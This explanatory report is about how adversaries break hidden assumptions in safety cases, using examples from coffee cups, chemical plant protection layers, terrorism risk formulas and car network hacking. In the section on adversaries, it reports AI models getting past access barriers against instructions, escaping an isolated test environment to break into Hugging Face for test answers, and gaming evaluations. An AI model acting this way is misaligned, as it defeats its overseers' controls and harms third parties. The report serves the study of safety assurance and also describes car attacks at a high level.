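# How adversaries invalidate the hidden assumptions inside AI safety arguments

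## Safety arguments and the assumptions they rest on

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal start of the method to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers now write safety cases for aircraft, cars and healthcare systems, and since 2024 AI researchers have applied the method to their most capable models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

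Every safety argument holds only if certain conditions are true. A safety case for a boiler may depend on the thermometer being accurate, and one for an AI model may depend on the model doing its best when tested. Authors state some of these conditions and leave others out, often because nobody noticed that the argument depended on them. A hidden assumption is a condition that a safety argument needs but neither states nor supports. Hidden assumptions sometimes fail by chance, but an attacker can also look for one to break.

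### What a safety case contains

The UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case, which Feakins and colleagues quote, requires a convincing argument that the system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". Somebody has to decide what the "given" application and environment are.

*Security-Informed Safety* (Netkachova and Bloomfield, 2016) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system that the safety case's authors want others to accept. Evidence is what supports the claim, such as test results or field experience, and the argument explains why the evidence supports it. An assumption is a claim that the authors assert as true without justifying it. Diagrams of safety cases usually also have boxes for context, which defines the terms in a claim and specifies where the claim applies.

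Bandur, Lawford and colleagues (2023) give a simple example in *Using Assurance Cases to Prevent Malicious Behaviour from Targeting Safety Vulnerabilities*. They wrote a safety case for a fast-food coffee cup, which they chose partly because it contains no software. Their top claim is that the cup is safe in its intended environment and uses. Context boxes define "safe" as not harming people and point to documents that describe the environment and uses. Two assumptions are attached to the claim. The first is that the cup has no toxic material built into it, so the analysis can concentrate on burns. The second is that the coffee may be anywhere from 80 to 100 degrees Celsius, which is hot enough to burn someone.

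Nobody can test "the cup is safe" directly, so the authors broke it into claims that somebody could check. They began with three: the requirements are right, the design meets them, and the factory builds what the designers drew. Then they asked how the cup could still be unsafe if all three were true. A customer might use it in a way nobody expected, or something might damage or alter it before use. So they widened the requirements claim to cover how people use the cup, and added a fourth claim about storage. With R for requirements, D for design, P for production and S for storage, the argument became:

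(R and D and P and S) → the cup is safe

Each of these breaks down further. Storage splits into four claims, one about protecting the cups before they go into service, one about protecting them during service, and two about instructions to the people who handle them. The claim about protection before service splits into three more, that the storeroom keeps moisture, pressure and toxic substances away from the cups, that each package shows storage instructions, and that somebody checks the storage every week and records the check. In a finished case the branches end in evidence, which here might be the log of those weekly checks.

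Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, explain how the claims in such a tree depend on one another. Assurance 2.0 is their method for building and challenging safety cases. A claim in the middle of the tree counts as true only when every claim directly beneath it is true, along with any side condition on that step. If one of them fails, the claim above it becomes unsupported, and so does everything further up. An unsupported claim may still be true. For example, a cup with a failed storage claim may be perfectly safe, even though the argument no longer shows that it is.

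In this scheme, a stated assumption is an endpoint of the tree. The authors mark it and justify it in words, with no supporting claims beneath it, and the software that draws the tree counts it as true. This is fairly generous, but a reader can at least find the assumption's box and object to it, whereas a hidden assumption has no box. The software also treats each step of the reasoning as sound until somebody attaches an objection, so an unnoticed gap looks the same in the tree as a step everyone approved.

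### Defeaters

Such an objection, called a defeater, is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small drone whose safety case includes the claim that it can fly safely in current wind conditions. The claim holds unless there is unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up, and that exception is the defeater. Anyone who accepted the claim was assuming, probably without noticing, that the air higher up behaves like the air that was measured.

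*Assurance 2.0* (2020), the method's founding manifesto, borrows two kinds of defeater from philosophy. A rebutting defeater is evidence that contradicts the claim. An undercutting defeater shows that the support for the claim is too weak to justify confidence in it. If a cup leaks boiling coffee onto a customer, that rebuts the claim that the cup is safe. If the storeroom inspector turns out to have filled in the weekly log from home, that undercuts the claim about storage, though the cups may still be fine. Usage varies, and *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) uses "undercutting" only for flaws in the reasoning and "undermining" for unreliable evidence.

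Both kinds turned up when a six-person outside team reviewed an argument that Google DeepMind had published about its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. DeepMind's researchers held that a model working covertly against its developer would need stealth at the level of the best humans and awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the reviewers looked for severe harm that had needed no stealth and offered two accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. CrowdStrike is the better rebuttal because Knight Capital falls short of the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, which was $1 billion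 in losses, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

The reviewers' undercutting defeater is harder to answer. DeepMind's paper cites "threat modelling and examples" as support for its premise that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of analogy. They also could not tell whether "the AI model" meant the language model alone or included the tools, memory and guardrails around it, so a basic assumption of the argument was hidden.

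A safety case's authors have to investigate any defeater that someone raises. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the case stands if the investigation refutes the defeater. If it confirms the defeater, the authors must change the case, and possibly the system, or openly accept the flaw as a small enough residual risk. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the rule strictly, treating the case as incomplete and its top claim as unsupported until the authors have dismissed or accepted every potential defeater.

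That rule only covers defeaters that somebody has thought of, and the people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists confirmation bias among the known weaknesses of the practice, along with doing assurance after the fact and treating safety cases as a paperwork exercise. Records don't help much either, because engineers document defeaters inconsistently and often leave out why they raised or dismissed one, as Gohar and colleagues found in a review of 46 papers.

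### Why safety engineers left the attacker out

So far, the cup's safety case doesn't consider anyone who wants to hurt a customer, which is normal for a safety case. Netkachova and Bloomfield describe safety as protecting the environment from the system, and security as protecting the system from the environment. The two fields developed their own regulations, standards and cultures. Menon and Vidalis add that the fields assess threats with different techniques and accept risk by different criteria, and that some central habits of safety engineering, such as redundancy, carry over poorly to security.

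Safety engineers could also justify leaving attackers to somebody else by pointing to custom-built hardware and software, and to an "air gap", meaning that the system had no connection to the outside world. Netkachova and Bloomfield call the air gap "often a myth". They also describe how good safety practice can help an attacker. Many railway and power systems stop when something goes wrong, which prevents accidents but makes it easier for an attacker who only wants to stop the trains.

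Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013), from the same research group, had already reread a safety case with an attacker in mind, in a paper also called *Security-Informed Safety*. They used an outline case for a device such as a smart sensor or an infusion pump, which feeds drugs into a patient. Its top claim was that the device, once deployed, delivers its service acceptably. Below that, the case had one branch for the present and one for the future. The present branch went through configuration, user training and the supply chain to a claim about an evaluated sample device.

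On the second reading, the hazards stayed the same, but the likelihood of each one ending in an accident changed. The problems began at the top of the safety case. People writing a safety case have to consider the system's environment, but Bloomfield and colleagues note that this is "often left implicit or factored out". Once attackers are part of the environment, the writers have to state who the attackers are, what resources they have, and what protection the case assumes from outside the device, such as a secure perimeter.

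The "later" branch of the safety argument had covered only benign events, such as failing components. But attackers get better over the years while defences weaken, which may shorten the working life that can be claimed for the equipment. Other claims kept their wording but became much harder to support, such as the claim that the supply chain delivers a device equivalent to the one the evaluators examined. Equivalence is already hard to show when a manufacturer makes "small" changes to a digital product, and it is a different problem when somebody may have tampered with the device during delivery. The evidence itself also became suspect, because an attacker could modify a development tool to insert malicious code or withhold its findings.

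Bloomfield and colleagues concluded that a "significant portion" of the case would have to address security explicitly, and that the design would sometimes have to change too, but they gave no count. The case was an illustrative skeleton, not one written for a real product, so their exercise is a good guide to where hidden assumptions occur but can't show how often real safety cases contain them.

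### The coffee cup with an attacker in the storeroom

Bandur and colleagues did the same with their cup example. The assumption about toxic material fails first. It is reasonable as long as nobody wants to poison customers, but a person with access to the factory can make it false. The decision to consider only burns is then no longer justified. They also noted that malicious intent could distort the cup's requirements, design and production, but they saw storage as most in need of protection. Malice could affect all four storage claims.

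In the check for toxic substances, for example, the safety case assumed that such substances could get into the cups only if conditions in the storeroom allowed it. That assumption is sensible for accidents, so inspecting the room is enough to rule them out, but a poisoner can bring poison in from elsewhere.

The original argument explicitly relied on people doing the right thing. It dealt with careless people by adding the weekly check, which a person also has to do. The authors write of this reliance, "For malicious intent that is definitely not true." Here is the storage branch before and after they rewrote it.

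| Claim with accidents in mind | Claim with malice in mind |
|---|---|
| The storeroom keeps moisture, pressure and toxic substances away from the cups | The packages sit in a restricted, monitored area where none of these can harm the cups, by accident or malicious action |
| Each package shows storage instructions | Nobody can remove or alter the instructions without leaving a noticeable trace |
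| Somebody checks the storage weekly and records the check | At least two people check weekly for damage and tampering, and sign a record that nobody can change |
| No claim about who has access | The operator vets everyone with access and re-evaluates them periodically |

The authors call the numbers in the third row placeholders. They first just added security claims next to the safety claims, but dropped this approach because it duplicated work and made it harder to see where the two sets of claims interfere with each other. They also noticed that the safety argument was about cups while the security argument was about packages of cups, since an intruder would open a package.

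Bandur and colleagues "do not completely agree" with some engineers' view that malice needs no separate treatment because a system that copes with careless behaviour will also cope with malicious behaviour. They give the example of a cup lid designed to prevent a spill when someone knocks the cup over. Unlike a person who knocks it over by accident, a malicious person could use knowledge of how the lid works to damage the part that prevents the spill, and the customer would still see an ordinary lid.

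### What counts as an adversary

An adversary is anyone or anything that chooses its actions for their effect on a safeguard or test, with or without ill will. A saboteur, unlike damp in a storeroom, picks out the one package with a broken seal. That the definition doesn't require ill will matters a great deal for AI.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for long periods. The model was working on a public benchmark in which entrants compete to train a small language model in the fewest steps. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model followed those. Technical barriers blocked its outside access, so it spent an hour finding a way past them and then posted its result. Earlier models had given up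 at that point, but it was no longer safe to assume that a blocked model would stop and return to its user. After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused access to the model, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and later restored limited access.

The model was an adversary because it picked its actions for their effect on a barrier. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it meant anyone harm. Its goal, insofar as it had one, was to finish the task as written.

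In a contrasting case, many of the same model's processes got stuck, and it issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on that machine. The command timed out, but it could have done real damage. No safeguard or test seems to have influenced the choice, so this was an ordinary near-accident of the kind that safety engineers have always planned for.

A day later OpenAI (2026) disclosed a more serious incident. Models taking a test of hacking skill had escaped from an environment that the company considered highly isolated, then broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to get the test's answers. OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI tightened the controls on its infrastructure. In August, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before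 Hugging Face breach* (2026) covered OpenAI's later investigation. OpenAI again attributed the behaviour to attempts to complete evaluations, and also found that training may have inadvertently reinforced some of that behaviour.

Adversaries can target tests as well as barriers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites experiments in which models could tell a test from real use, known as evaluation awareness, and others in which models gamed tests of their performance. A model acts as an adversary when it chooses its answers to produce a particular test result, not merely when it can recognize a test. Its motive has no bearing on whether the barrier held, but may affect the remedy, since better training might rid a model of a bad habit but will not reform a human attacker.

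### Four kinds of AI safety argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to build safety cases for AI that the UK's AI Security Institute and others have since built on. It starts with the claim that a developer's AI systems won't cause a catastrophe and breaks it into narrower claims, such as that the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) won't leave the server. The developer then has to justify its assumptions about the setting, such as that companies with permission to retrain the model will follow the terms of service.

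The next step is the argument about the AI itself, and Clymer and colleagues distinguish four kinds. An inability argument is that the system lacks the capability to cause the harm, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. A control argument is that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the system tried to cause it. A trustworthiness argument is that the system could cause the harm but won't, because it reliably behaves as intended. A deference argument is that AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers judge the other systems to be safe. They expected developers to move through the four in that order as models grew more capable.

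Feakins and colleagues, who are safety engineers, object that AI researchers tend to use the method after the fact, arguing that a model is safe to release because its developer tested it and found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers also run tests, but their safety case rests on decisions they made throughout the design process. The objection is stronger when the system being tested, unlike an aircraft engine, can influence the result.

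From here on, this report considers only inability and control arguments, because both depend on what an adversary can do. In each, a red team (people or models assigned to attack a system to test its safeguards) tries to work out how a user or the model could cause harm. Clymer and colleagues require the red team to be "sufficiently competitive" with users and AI systems at finding ways to cause harm. They concede that this could be hard to justify, since no red team is likely to think of everything.

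How much a doubt about one argument matters depends on how heavily the safety case relies on that argument. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists defeaters for one AI safety case, including the possibility that a model uses strategies with no human analogue, so that a comparison with human skill understates the risk. The paper leaves this defeater unresolved for the inability argument but treats it as less serious for the case as a whole, which relies mostly on control. This is somewhat reassuring, provided the controls also work against strategies that no human would have tried.

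## Why figures for accidental failure say little about attack

A safety case that relies on several safeguards has to estimate how often all of them will fail at once. Chemical engineers have done this for decades with layer of protection analysis (LOPA), in which each layer is a safeguard meant to stop the same accident independently of the others. In *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) say engineers have probably carried out several million of these analyses. Bridges and Dowell helped invent the method. They expect its answers to be right to within an order of magnitude if the analyst follows the rules, most importantly that the layers must be independent.

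### Multiplying the layers

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. The pressure control on a chemical tank fails once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. Three layers stand between that fault and a burst tank. An operator should respond to an alarm, but fails to one time in ten. An automatic shutdown also fails one time in ten, and a relief valve fails one time in a hundred. If the layers are independent, the accident rate is:

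0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00001 a year

That is one burst tank in 100,000 years. The company adds another layer if this is more than the rate it is willing to tolerate.

*Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020) gives the general formula as λ × p, where λ is the expected number of faults a year and p is the probability that every layer fails when a fault occurs. This formula holds whether or not the layers are independent, but the analyst assumes independence when calculating p by multiplying the layers' separate failure probabilities.

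If there is also a 1% chance each year of an attack that defeats all three layers together half the time, attacks add 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 burst tanks a year, or one in 200 years. That is 500 times the accident rate. Better equipment barely helps, because a relief valve ten times as reliable would cut the accident rate to 0.000001 but leave the total at about 0.005. For attacks to add no more risk than accidents do, the yearly chance of an attack would have to be at most 1 in 50,000, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could support that figure.

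### Common causes, with and without an attacker

The attack in this example is a common cause, a single event or weakness that defeats several safeguards at once. Engineers were dealing with common causes long before they worried about attackers. Bridges and Dowell describe companies that took one shutdown system, with two sensors, two valves and a single computer, and counted it as two systems, each with one sensor and one valve. This lowers the calculated failure probability, but both "systems" stop working if the computer fails.

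People can also be a common cause of failure. Bridges and colleagues let an analyst count a work group, such as one shift of operators, only once in any scenario. AI agents assigned to check one another raise the same problem if they cooperate.

Relief valves show how far off a figure can be even when nobody means any harm. Studies at several companies put a relief valve's chance of failing at between 0.001 and 0.02. But the same pipe often has other valves, which workers close for maintenance and are supposed to reopen. The chance that someone had left one of these closed was about 0.01 to 0.04, even when it was tagged as sealed open. The industry's guidelines committee therefore told plants to assume a failure probability of 0.1 for the whole arrangement until they could show that theirs was lower. In the illustration, that change alone would raise the accident rate tenfold.

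When layers share a cause, Bridges and colleagues tell analysts to switch from LOPA to a fault tree or an event tree. Casey's *Limitations and misuse of LOPA* explains that a fault tree can handle common causes because it works with minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that produce the accident. In the tank example, one cut set contains the pressure fault and all three layer failures, and another contains only a successful attack. The fault tree represents this structure correctly, but someone still has to supply a probability for the attack.

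Tantawy and colleagues tried to do this for the two computer systems that run a typical plant. The control system keeps the process going, and the safety system shuts it down in an emergency. Plants give them separate sensors, valves and power supplies, so it is reasonable to multiply their probabilities of physical failure to get the probability that both fail. But many plants also connect the two systems by a data link. An attacker might break into the safety system directly, or break into the control system first and cross the link, which may be easier because the safety system trusts the control system. The Triton malware attacked a real safety system of this kind.

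Let c be the chance that an attacker takes over the control system, s the chance of breaking into the safety system directly, and k the chance of crossing the link from one to the other. If attacks in the opposite direction are ignored, the formula in *Cyber LOPA* reduces to:

P(both taken over) = c × (s + k − s × k)

If c = 0.1, s = 0.01 and k = 0.5, again as an illustration, the chance of losing both systems is about 0.05. With no link between them, it would be 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, about 50 times lower.

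Even the lower figure may be optimistic. Tantawy and colleagues treat the two break-ins as independent once the link is gone, but the same person may attempt both, and an attacker skilled enough to take over one system is more likely than average to take over the other. A plant's maintenance records would not help estimate any of these probabilities. Tantawy and colleagues suggest using attack trees, which list the routes into a system, and penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in.

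### What 3,000 clean tests can show

Testing has a similar limit. Suppose a system passes 3,000 random tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p per test, the chance of this is (1 − p)^3000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.001. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. After n tests without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3.

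This 3/n rule works only if the testers notice every failure and draw their inputs at random from the mix the system will meet in use, which reliability engineers call the operational profile. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) set out two more conditions for this sort of reasoning. The chance of failure must not drift over time, and successive inputs must not depend too much on each other. They thought both were plausible for real systems in ordinary use.

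Suppose that one input in a million triggers a dangerous fault. 3,000 random tests would have only about a 0.3% chance of finding it. The testers' claim that the failure rate is below 0.1% would still be true, since one in a million is far lower. But an attacker who finds the input can use it every time, so the failure rate under attack would be 100%.

An attacker may not take long to find a fault that only one input in a million sets off. Trying a thousand random inputs a second would find it in about 17 minutes on average, and an attacker who had studied the design might not have to guess at all. More testing doesn't fix this, because three million clean tests would lower the bound on the failure rate to one in a million but would still almost certainly miss a fault that one input in a billion sets off.

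Littlewood and colleagues concluded that security has no fixed operational profile. Attackers drop a line of attack once it seems exhausted, and they sometimes see their job as "to invent that which has not been thought of". Littlewood and colleagues also wondered whether they were overstating this, because nature surprises engineers too, and to a system's owner one unforeseen input looks much like another. But that comparison seems to go too far, because attackers, unlike storms, repeat what has worked.

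### Measuring effort instead of time

Littlewood and colleagues wanted a measure of security as useful as mean time to failure is for reliability. Official ratings at the time, such as the levels in the US government's Orange Book, mostly reflected which safeguards the developers had put in, so a higher rating did not guarantee that a system was harder to break into. Elapsed time was a poor measure too, because a weak system can run for years without a breach if nobody attacks it.

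They proposed using the attacker's effort instead, which includes money, time, skill and experience. Effort also covers attacks in which time spent on the target hardly matters. For example, an attacker may practise on another copy of the system, or offer an employee a bribe, whose chance of success depends on its size.

If E is the effort needed for the next breach, then

R(e) = P(E > e)

is the probability that the system withstands an attack on which somebody spends effort e. An owner could then claim, for example, a 90% chance of withstanding a month's work by a skilled team.

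The shape of R(e) is harder to determine. In the simplest model, each extra unit of effort has the same chance of success, just as many machines have the same chance of failing in each hour of running. But attackers probably try their best ideas first, which would make success less likely as they go on. They also learn from failure, which would make success more likely. The paper's example is an attacker who guesses passwords at random without repeating any. With 1,000 possible passwords, the first guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance, and after 900 wrong guesses the next has a 1 in 100 chance. Even before breaking in, the attacker could sell the list of wrong guesses to somebody else.

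Littlewood and colleagues thought these two tendencies might roughly cancel out, but said that only experiments could settle it. They also didn't know whether unlimited effort always succeeds, or how to add up the efforts of several attackers. The simplest model treats a hundred people who each spend a day as equal to one person who spends a hundred days, an assumption they called "very naïve".

To estimate the chance of a breach over the system's lifetime, an owner also needs to forecast how much effort attackers will spend each year. The paper deliberately omits this forecast because it treats security as a property of the system under a given amount of effort, whereas the amount depends on the system's surroundings. It gives no unit for effort and describes the work as tentative. *Towards operational measures of computer security* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1995) followed it with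 two experiments on the problems of measuring effort and reward.

### The dispute over threat × vulnerability × consequence

Governments want to forecast attacks when they decide which bridges or power stations to protect. FEMA's *Definition of Risk*, a training page from the US emergency agency, describes a widely used method of multiplying three numbers for each target: the probability of an attack (threat), the probability that it succeeds (vulnerability) and the damage if it does (consequence).

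Cox (2008) argued in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* that the formula ignores correlations between its three numbers, that the resulting risks don't add up properly, and that the scores can't show how best to divide a budget. He also considered the numbers subjective and ambiguous. To see why correlations matter, suppose a guard forgets to lock a gate one day in ten, and an intruder comes one day in ten. Multiplying gives a break-in on 1% of days. But if the intruder checks the gate first and comes only when it is unlocked, break-ins happen on 10% of days.

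Barry Ezell and colleagues defended probabilistic methods in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They called expected consequences a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, and that a terrorist attack is no different in that respect from an earthquake or an engine failure.

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives examples in which attackers, unlike earthquakes, respond to the risk assessment itself. In one, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker learns of the ranking, avoids the top two because the defender may be ready for them, avoids the bottom two because they look too hard, and picks the middle one. Whatever order the experts choose, the two attacks they rank as most likely never happen.

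Another of their examples works even if the assessment stays secret. An attacker can attempt plan A, which both sides give a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which they give 60%. A success would kill a million people. The defender can afford to cut the toll to 100,000 for one plan, or to 200,000 for both. B looks like the attacker's better bet, so a simple analysis puts the whole budget into defending against B. But the attacker may be able to find out beforehand whether a plan will work. Brown and Cox's figures give these expected deaths:

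| What the attacker can find out first | Whole budget on B | Budget split between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that would change the choice | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work, choosing A if both will | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who doesn't know which row applies can split the budget and avoid the worst outcome. Brown and Cox recommend this approach, known as robust optimisation, in which the defender chooses the option whose worst expected loss is smallest. Cox's earlier paper favoured a related method, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each defence before choosing a defence.

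Records of past attacks can also mislead. In this hypothetical record, also from Brown and Cox, some attackers are elite and the rest are ordinary, but the defender sees only the bottom row.

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

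The defender would conclude that A is the bigger weakness, although B works better for both groups of attackers. A looks worse only because nearly all the elite attackers chose it. If the defender strengthens A and everyone moves to B, with each group's success rate for B unchanged, the overall share of successful attacks will rise from 29% to about 49%.

Ezell answered in a letter that intelligence analysts obviously take account of what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove the alternatives would work at full scale. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, responded that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they don't have, and that one small counterexample is enough to refute a general claim.

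Brown and Cox's counterexample is correct, but it refutes less than they suggest. An analyst who knew that the attacker could research plan B would give B a 60% chance and A a 40% chance, and ordinary probability would then recommend splitting the budget. Brown and Cox accept that such modelling is possible, so Ezell's general point about probability still holds. The three-number formula does badly because it leaves out what the attacker might learn. Brown and Cox also claim that experts predict what adversaries will do slightly worse than chance would. Their main evidence is Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasting, which is suggestive but did not test attack estimates.

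A National Research Council committee had reached a similar view in its *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010). It found that the department's models of earthquakes, floods and hurricanes, which multiply the same three numbers, were near the state of the art. Even in these mature models, uncertainty by a factor of three to ten was not unusual. The committee judged the multiplication inadequate for terrorism because the three numbers depend on one another, and changing one feeds back into the others. Analysts could in principle capture the dependence with conditional probabilities and still multiply, but the committee saw no such simple way to represent the feedback.

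### Which numbers survive

The tank's figure of 0.00001 is still valid as an accident rate if the layers are independent and the plant's own records support the numbers. But according to Bridges and colleagues, many analysts take values from a published list and never check them against the equipment on site.

Accidental failure figures can still be useful against an attacker, for any layer the attacker can't reach. Suppose the attack on the tank defeats the alarm and the automatic shutdown half the time but cannot affect the relief valve, which is purely mechanical. The valve still fails one time in a hundred, so the attack causes 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.00005 burst tanks a year. That is five times the accident rate instead of 500 times. The safety case would have to show that the valve is out of reach, including for somebody on site.

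The 3/n bound still holds for ordinary use. Having a red team make 3,000 attempts doesn't extend it to attack, because the attempts are neither random nor independent, and real attackers may try something else. The red team's result is still evidence about attackers of similar skill who make a similar effort. A measured rate of breaches may also be usable where a system faces a steady stream of small attacks by many different people. Littlewood and colleagues thought a system's owner might reasonably treat such attacks as random, though one determined expert would invalidate the figure.

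Damage estimates remain fairly reliable for attacks, since a tank contains the same chemicals whether an accident or an attacker bursts it, but an attacker can choose the hour when most people are nearby. The yearly probability of an attack is the least reliable figure. A safety case can sometimes avoid it by giving the chance that the safeguards hold if a particular kind of adversary attacks. In the tank example, the safety case would report the one-half and leave the 1% yearly probability of attack for a separate argument.

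## Cars: trusted internal messages and honest tests

A modern car contains dozens of small computers called electronic control units. One runs the engine, another the brakes, and others the airbags, door locks and radio. *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* (Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues, 2011) cited an estimate of up to 70 units in a luxury car. The units have to exchange information so that, for example, the radio can get louder as the car speeds up. A separate wire between every pair would be heavy and expensive, so they share one or two internal networks. The usual design is the Controller Area Network (CAN), which Bosch introduced in 1986.

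On CAN, a unit broadcasts each message to every other unit on the network. The message starts with a number that gives its subject, such as wheel speed, followed by up to eight bytes of data and a checksum. It has no field to identify or authenticate the sender. Each unit uses the subject number to determine whether to act on the message.

The 15-bit checksum is there to catch electrical noise. A message that noise has completely scrambled has only a 1 in 32,768 chance of matching its checksum, but a forged message always matches.

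The hidden assumption was that every message on the network comes from a part of the car that is working as intended. This was reasonable in 1986, because the manufacturer had installed everything on the network and the network had no outside connections. Proof of origin would also have taken up much of an eight-byte message. Checkoway and colleagues point out that anyone close enough to tamper with a car's electronics was also close enough to do serious damage by hand.

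### An attacker on the internal network

Koscher, Czeskis and colleagues (2010) tested the assumption in *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile*. They bought two cars of the same 2009 model, connected a laptop to the diagnostic port that mechanics use, and sent their own messages. They experimented first on parked cars, then on a car raised on stands with its wheels turning, and finally on a closed runway.

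The researchers could falsify the speedometer, stop the engine and lock individual brakes. They could also release the brakes so that the car did not slow down however hard the driver pressed the pedal. In principle, an attacker who controlled almost any one unit could do the same, because the other units could not tell its messages from genuine ones. The researchers also showed that malicious software could erase itself after a crash, so that investigators would see what looked like an ordinary accident.

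Many of the dangerous commands had a legitimate purpose, since factories and garages need to test brakes and install new software. The manufacturer's standards therefore specified when each unit should refuse them. Koscher and colleagues found that the car often lacked these protections.

| What the standards required | What the car did |
|---|---|
| Units refuse an order to stop communicating when obeying would be unsafe, as in a moving car | Units obeyed while the car was being driven |
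| The engine unit refuses to start a software update while the engine is running | It accepted, and the engine stopped |
| Units refuse unsafe test commands, such as releasing the brakes in motion, unless the tester proves authority | Some of these commands worked without any proof |
| Units with safety or anti-theft functions check a secret key before they accept new software | The unit with the car's mobile phone link never used the result of its check |
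| A unit that joins the two internal networks accepts new software only from the more trusted one | The phone-link unit, which was on both, accepted it from the less trusted one |

A safety case for this car could have cited the standards as evidence that no test command would release the brakes at speed. That evidence would have depended on the units following the standards. They didn't, even before any attack, and someone could have discovered this by sending the forbidden commands and checking the result. The trust in internal messages was harder to fix because it was part of the network's design.

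### The answer to the physical-access objection

Critics replied that an attacker who can plug a laptop into a car can also cut its brake lines. In a 2011 paper, Checkoway and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, called this criticism "justifiable". It was a good reason to think that car hacking added little to the dangers drivers already faced, although a cut brake line leaves evidence and the attacker can't choose when it fails.

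So the researchers looked for attacks that didn't require touching the car. They sorted these into indirect physical access (through a mechanic's equipment or a disc that the owner plays), short-range wireless and long-range wireless. In all three groups, they found flaws that gave control of the car, including flaws in its Bluetooth system and mobile phone link. In one test, a single command made two cars more than 1,000 miles apart chime, a response chosen for safety. In another, the researchers remotely unlocked their car and started its engine, and an accomplice without a key drove it back and forth.

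The phone link was partly a safety feature, because it let the car report a crash. But it also connected the internal network to the outside world, so the old argument about physical access no longer applied. Checkoway and colleagues tested one moderately priced sedan and did not try to find out how many other models had the same flaws. They knew of no real attacks and described scenarios of mass sabotage as "highly speculative".

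Their most useful finding for anyone who writes safety cases is that virtually all the flaws occurred where code from one organisation met code from another. The phone link's software modem, for instance, came from a supplier as a finished product. The researchers found a vulnerability in the code that connected the modem to the rest of the unit, but none in the modem itself. The programmers who wrote the connecting code seem not to have understood what the modem's programmers had assumed.

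Car makers buy electronics much as they buy mechanical parts. They write a specification and pay for a part that meets it, often without ever seeing the source code. Each supplier tests its own part, but Checkoway and colleagues write that "assumptions not embodied in the specifications are difficult to unravel". In a safety case built the same way, the claim about the whole car could be false even if the claim about each part were true.

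### The Jeep Cherokee

The industry continued to rely on the physical-access argument. Security researchers Chris Valasek and Charlie Miller demonstrated attacks on a Ford Escape and a Toyota Prius over a wired connection. Toyota replied that the industry focused on preventing remote attacks and that Toyota's own systems were "robust and secure". *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) describes the remote attack the two researchers developed next.

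Valasek and Miller compared the internal layouts of many models and picked the 2014 Jeep Cherokee, partly because its radio was connected to both internal networks. It also had adaptive cruise control, lane keeping and automatic parking. These features can prevent accidents, but they require the brakes and steering to accept commands from a computer. Koscher and colleagues had not reported any control over steering. In the Jeep, Valasek and Miller could affect both steering and braking over the mobile phone network, without ever having modified the car.

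The Jeep did have a barrier between the radio's main computer and the internal networks, a separate chip that did not let the radio send arbitrary messages. The designers had assumed that the chip would keep running their software, but it accepted new software without checking where it came from. Miller (2019), in *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car*, writes that such a check would have made the attack so much harder that he and Valasek would probably have stopped at the radio.

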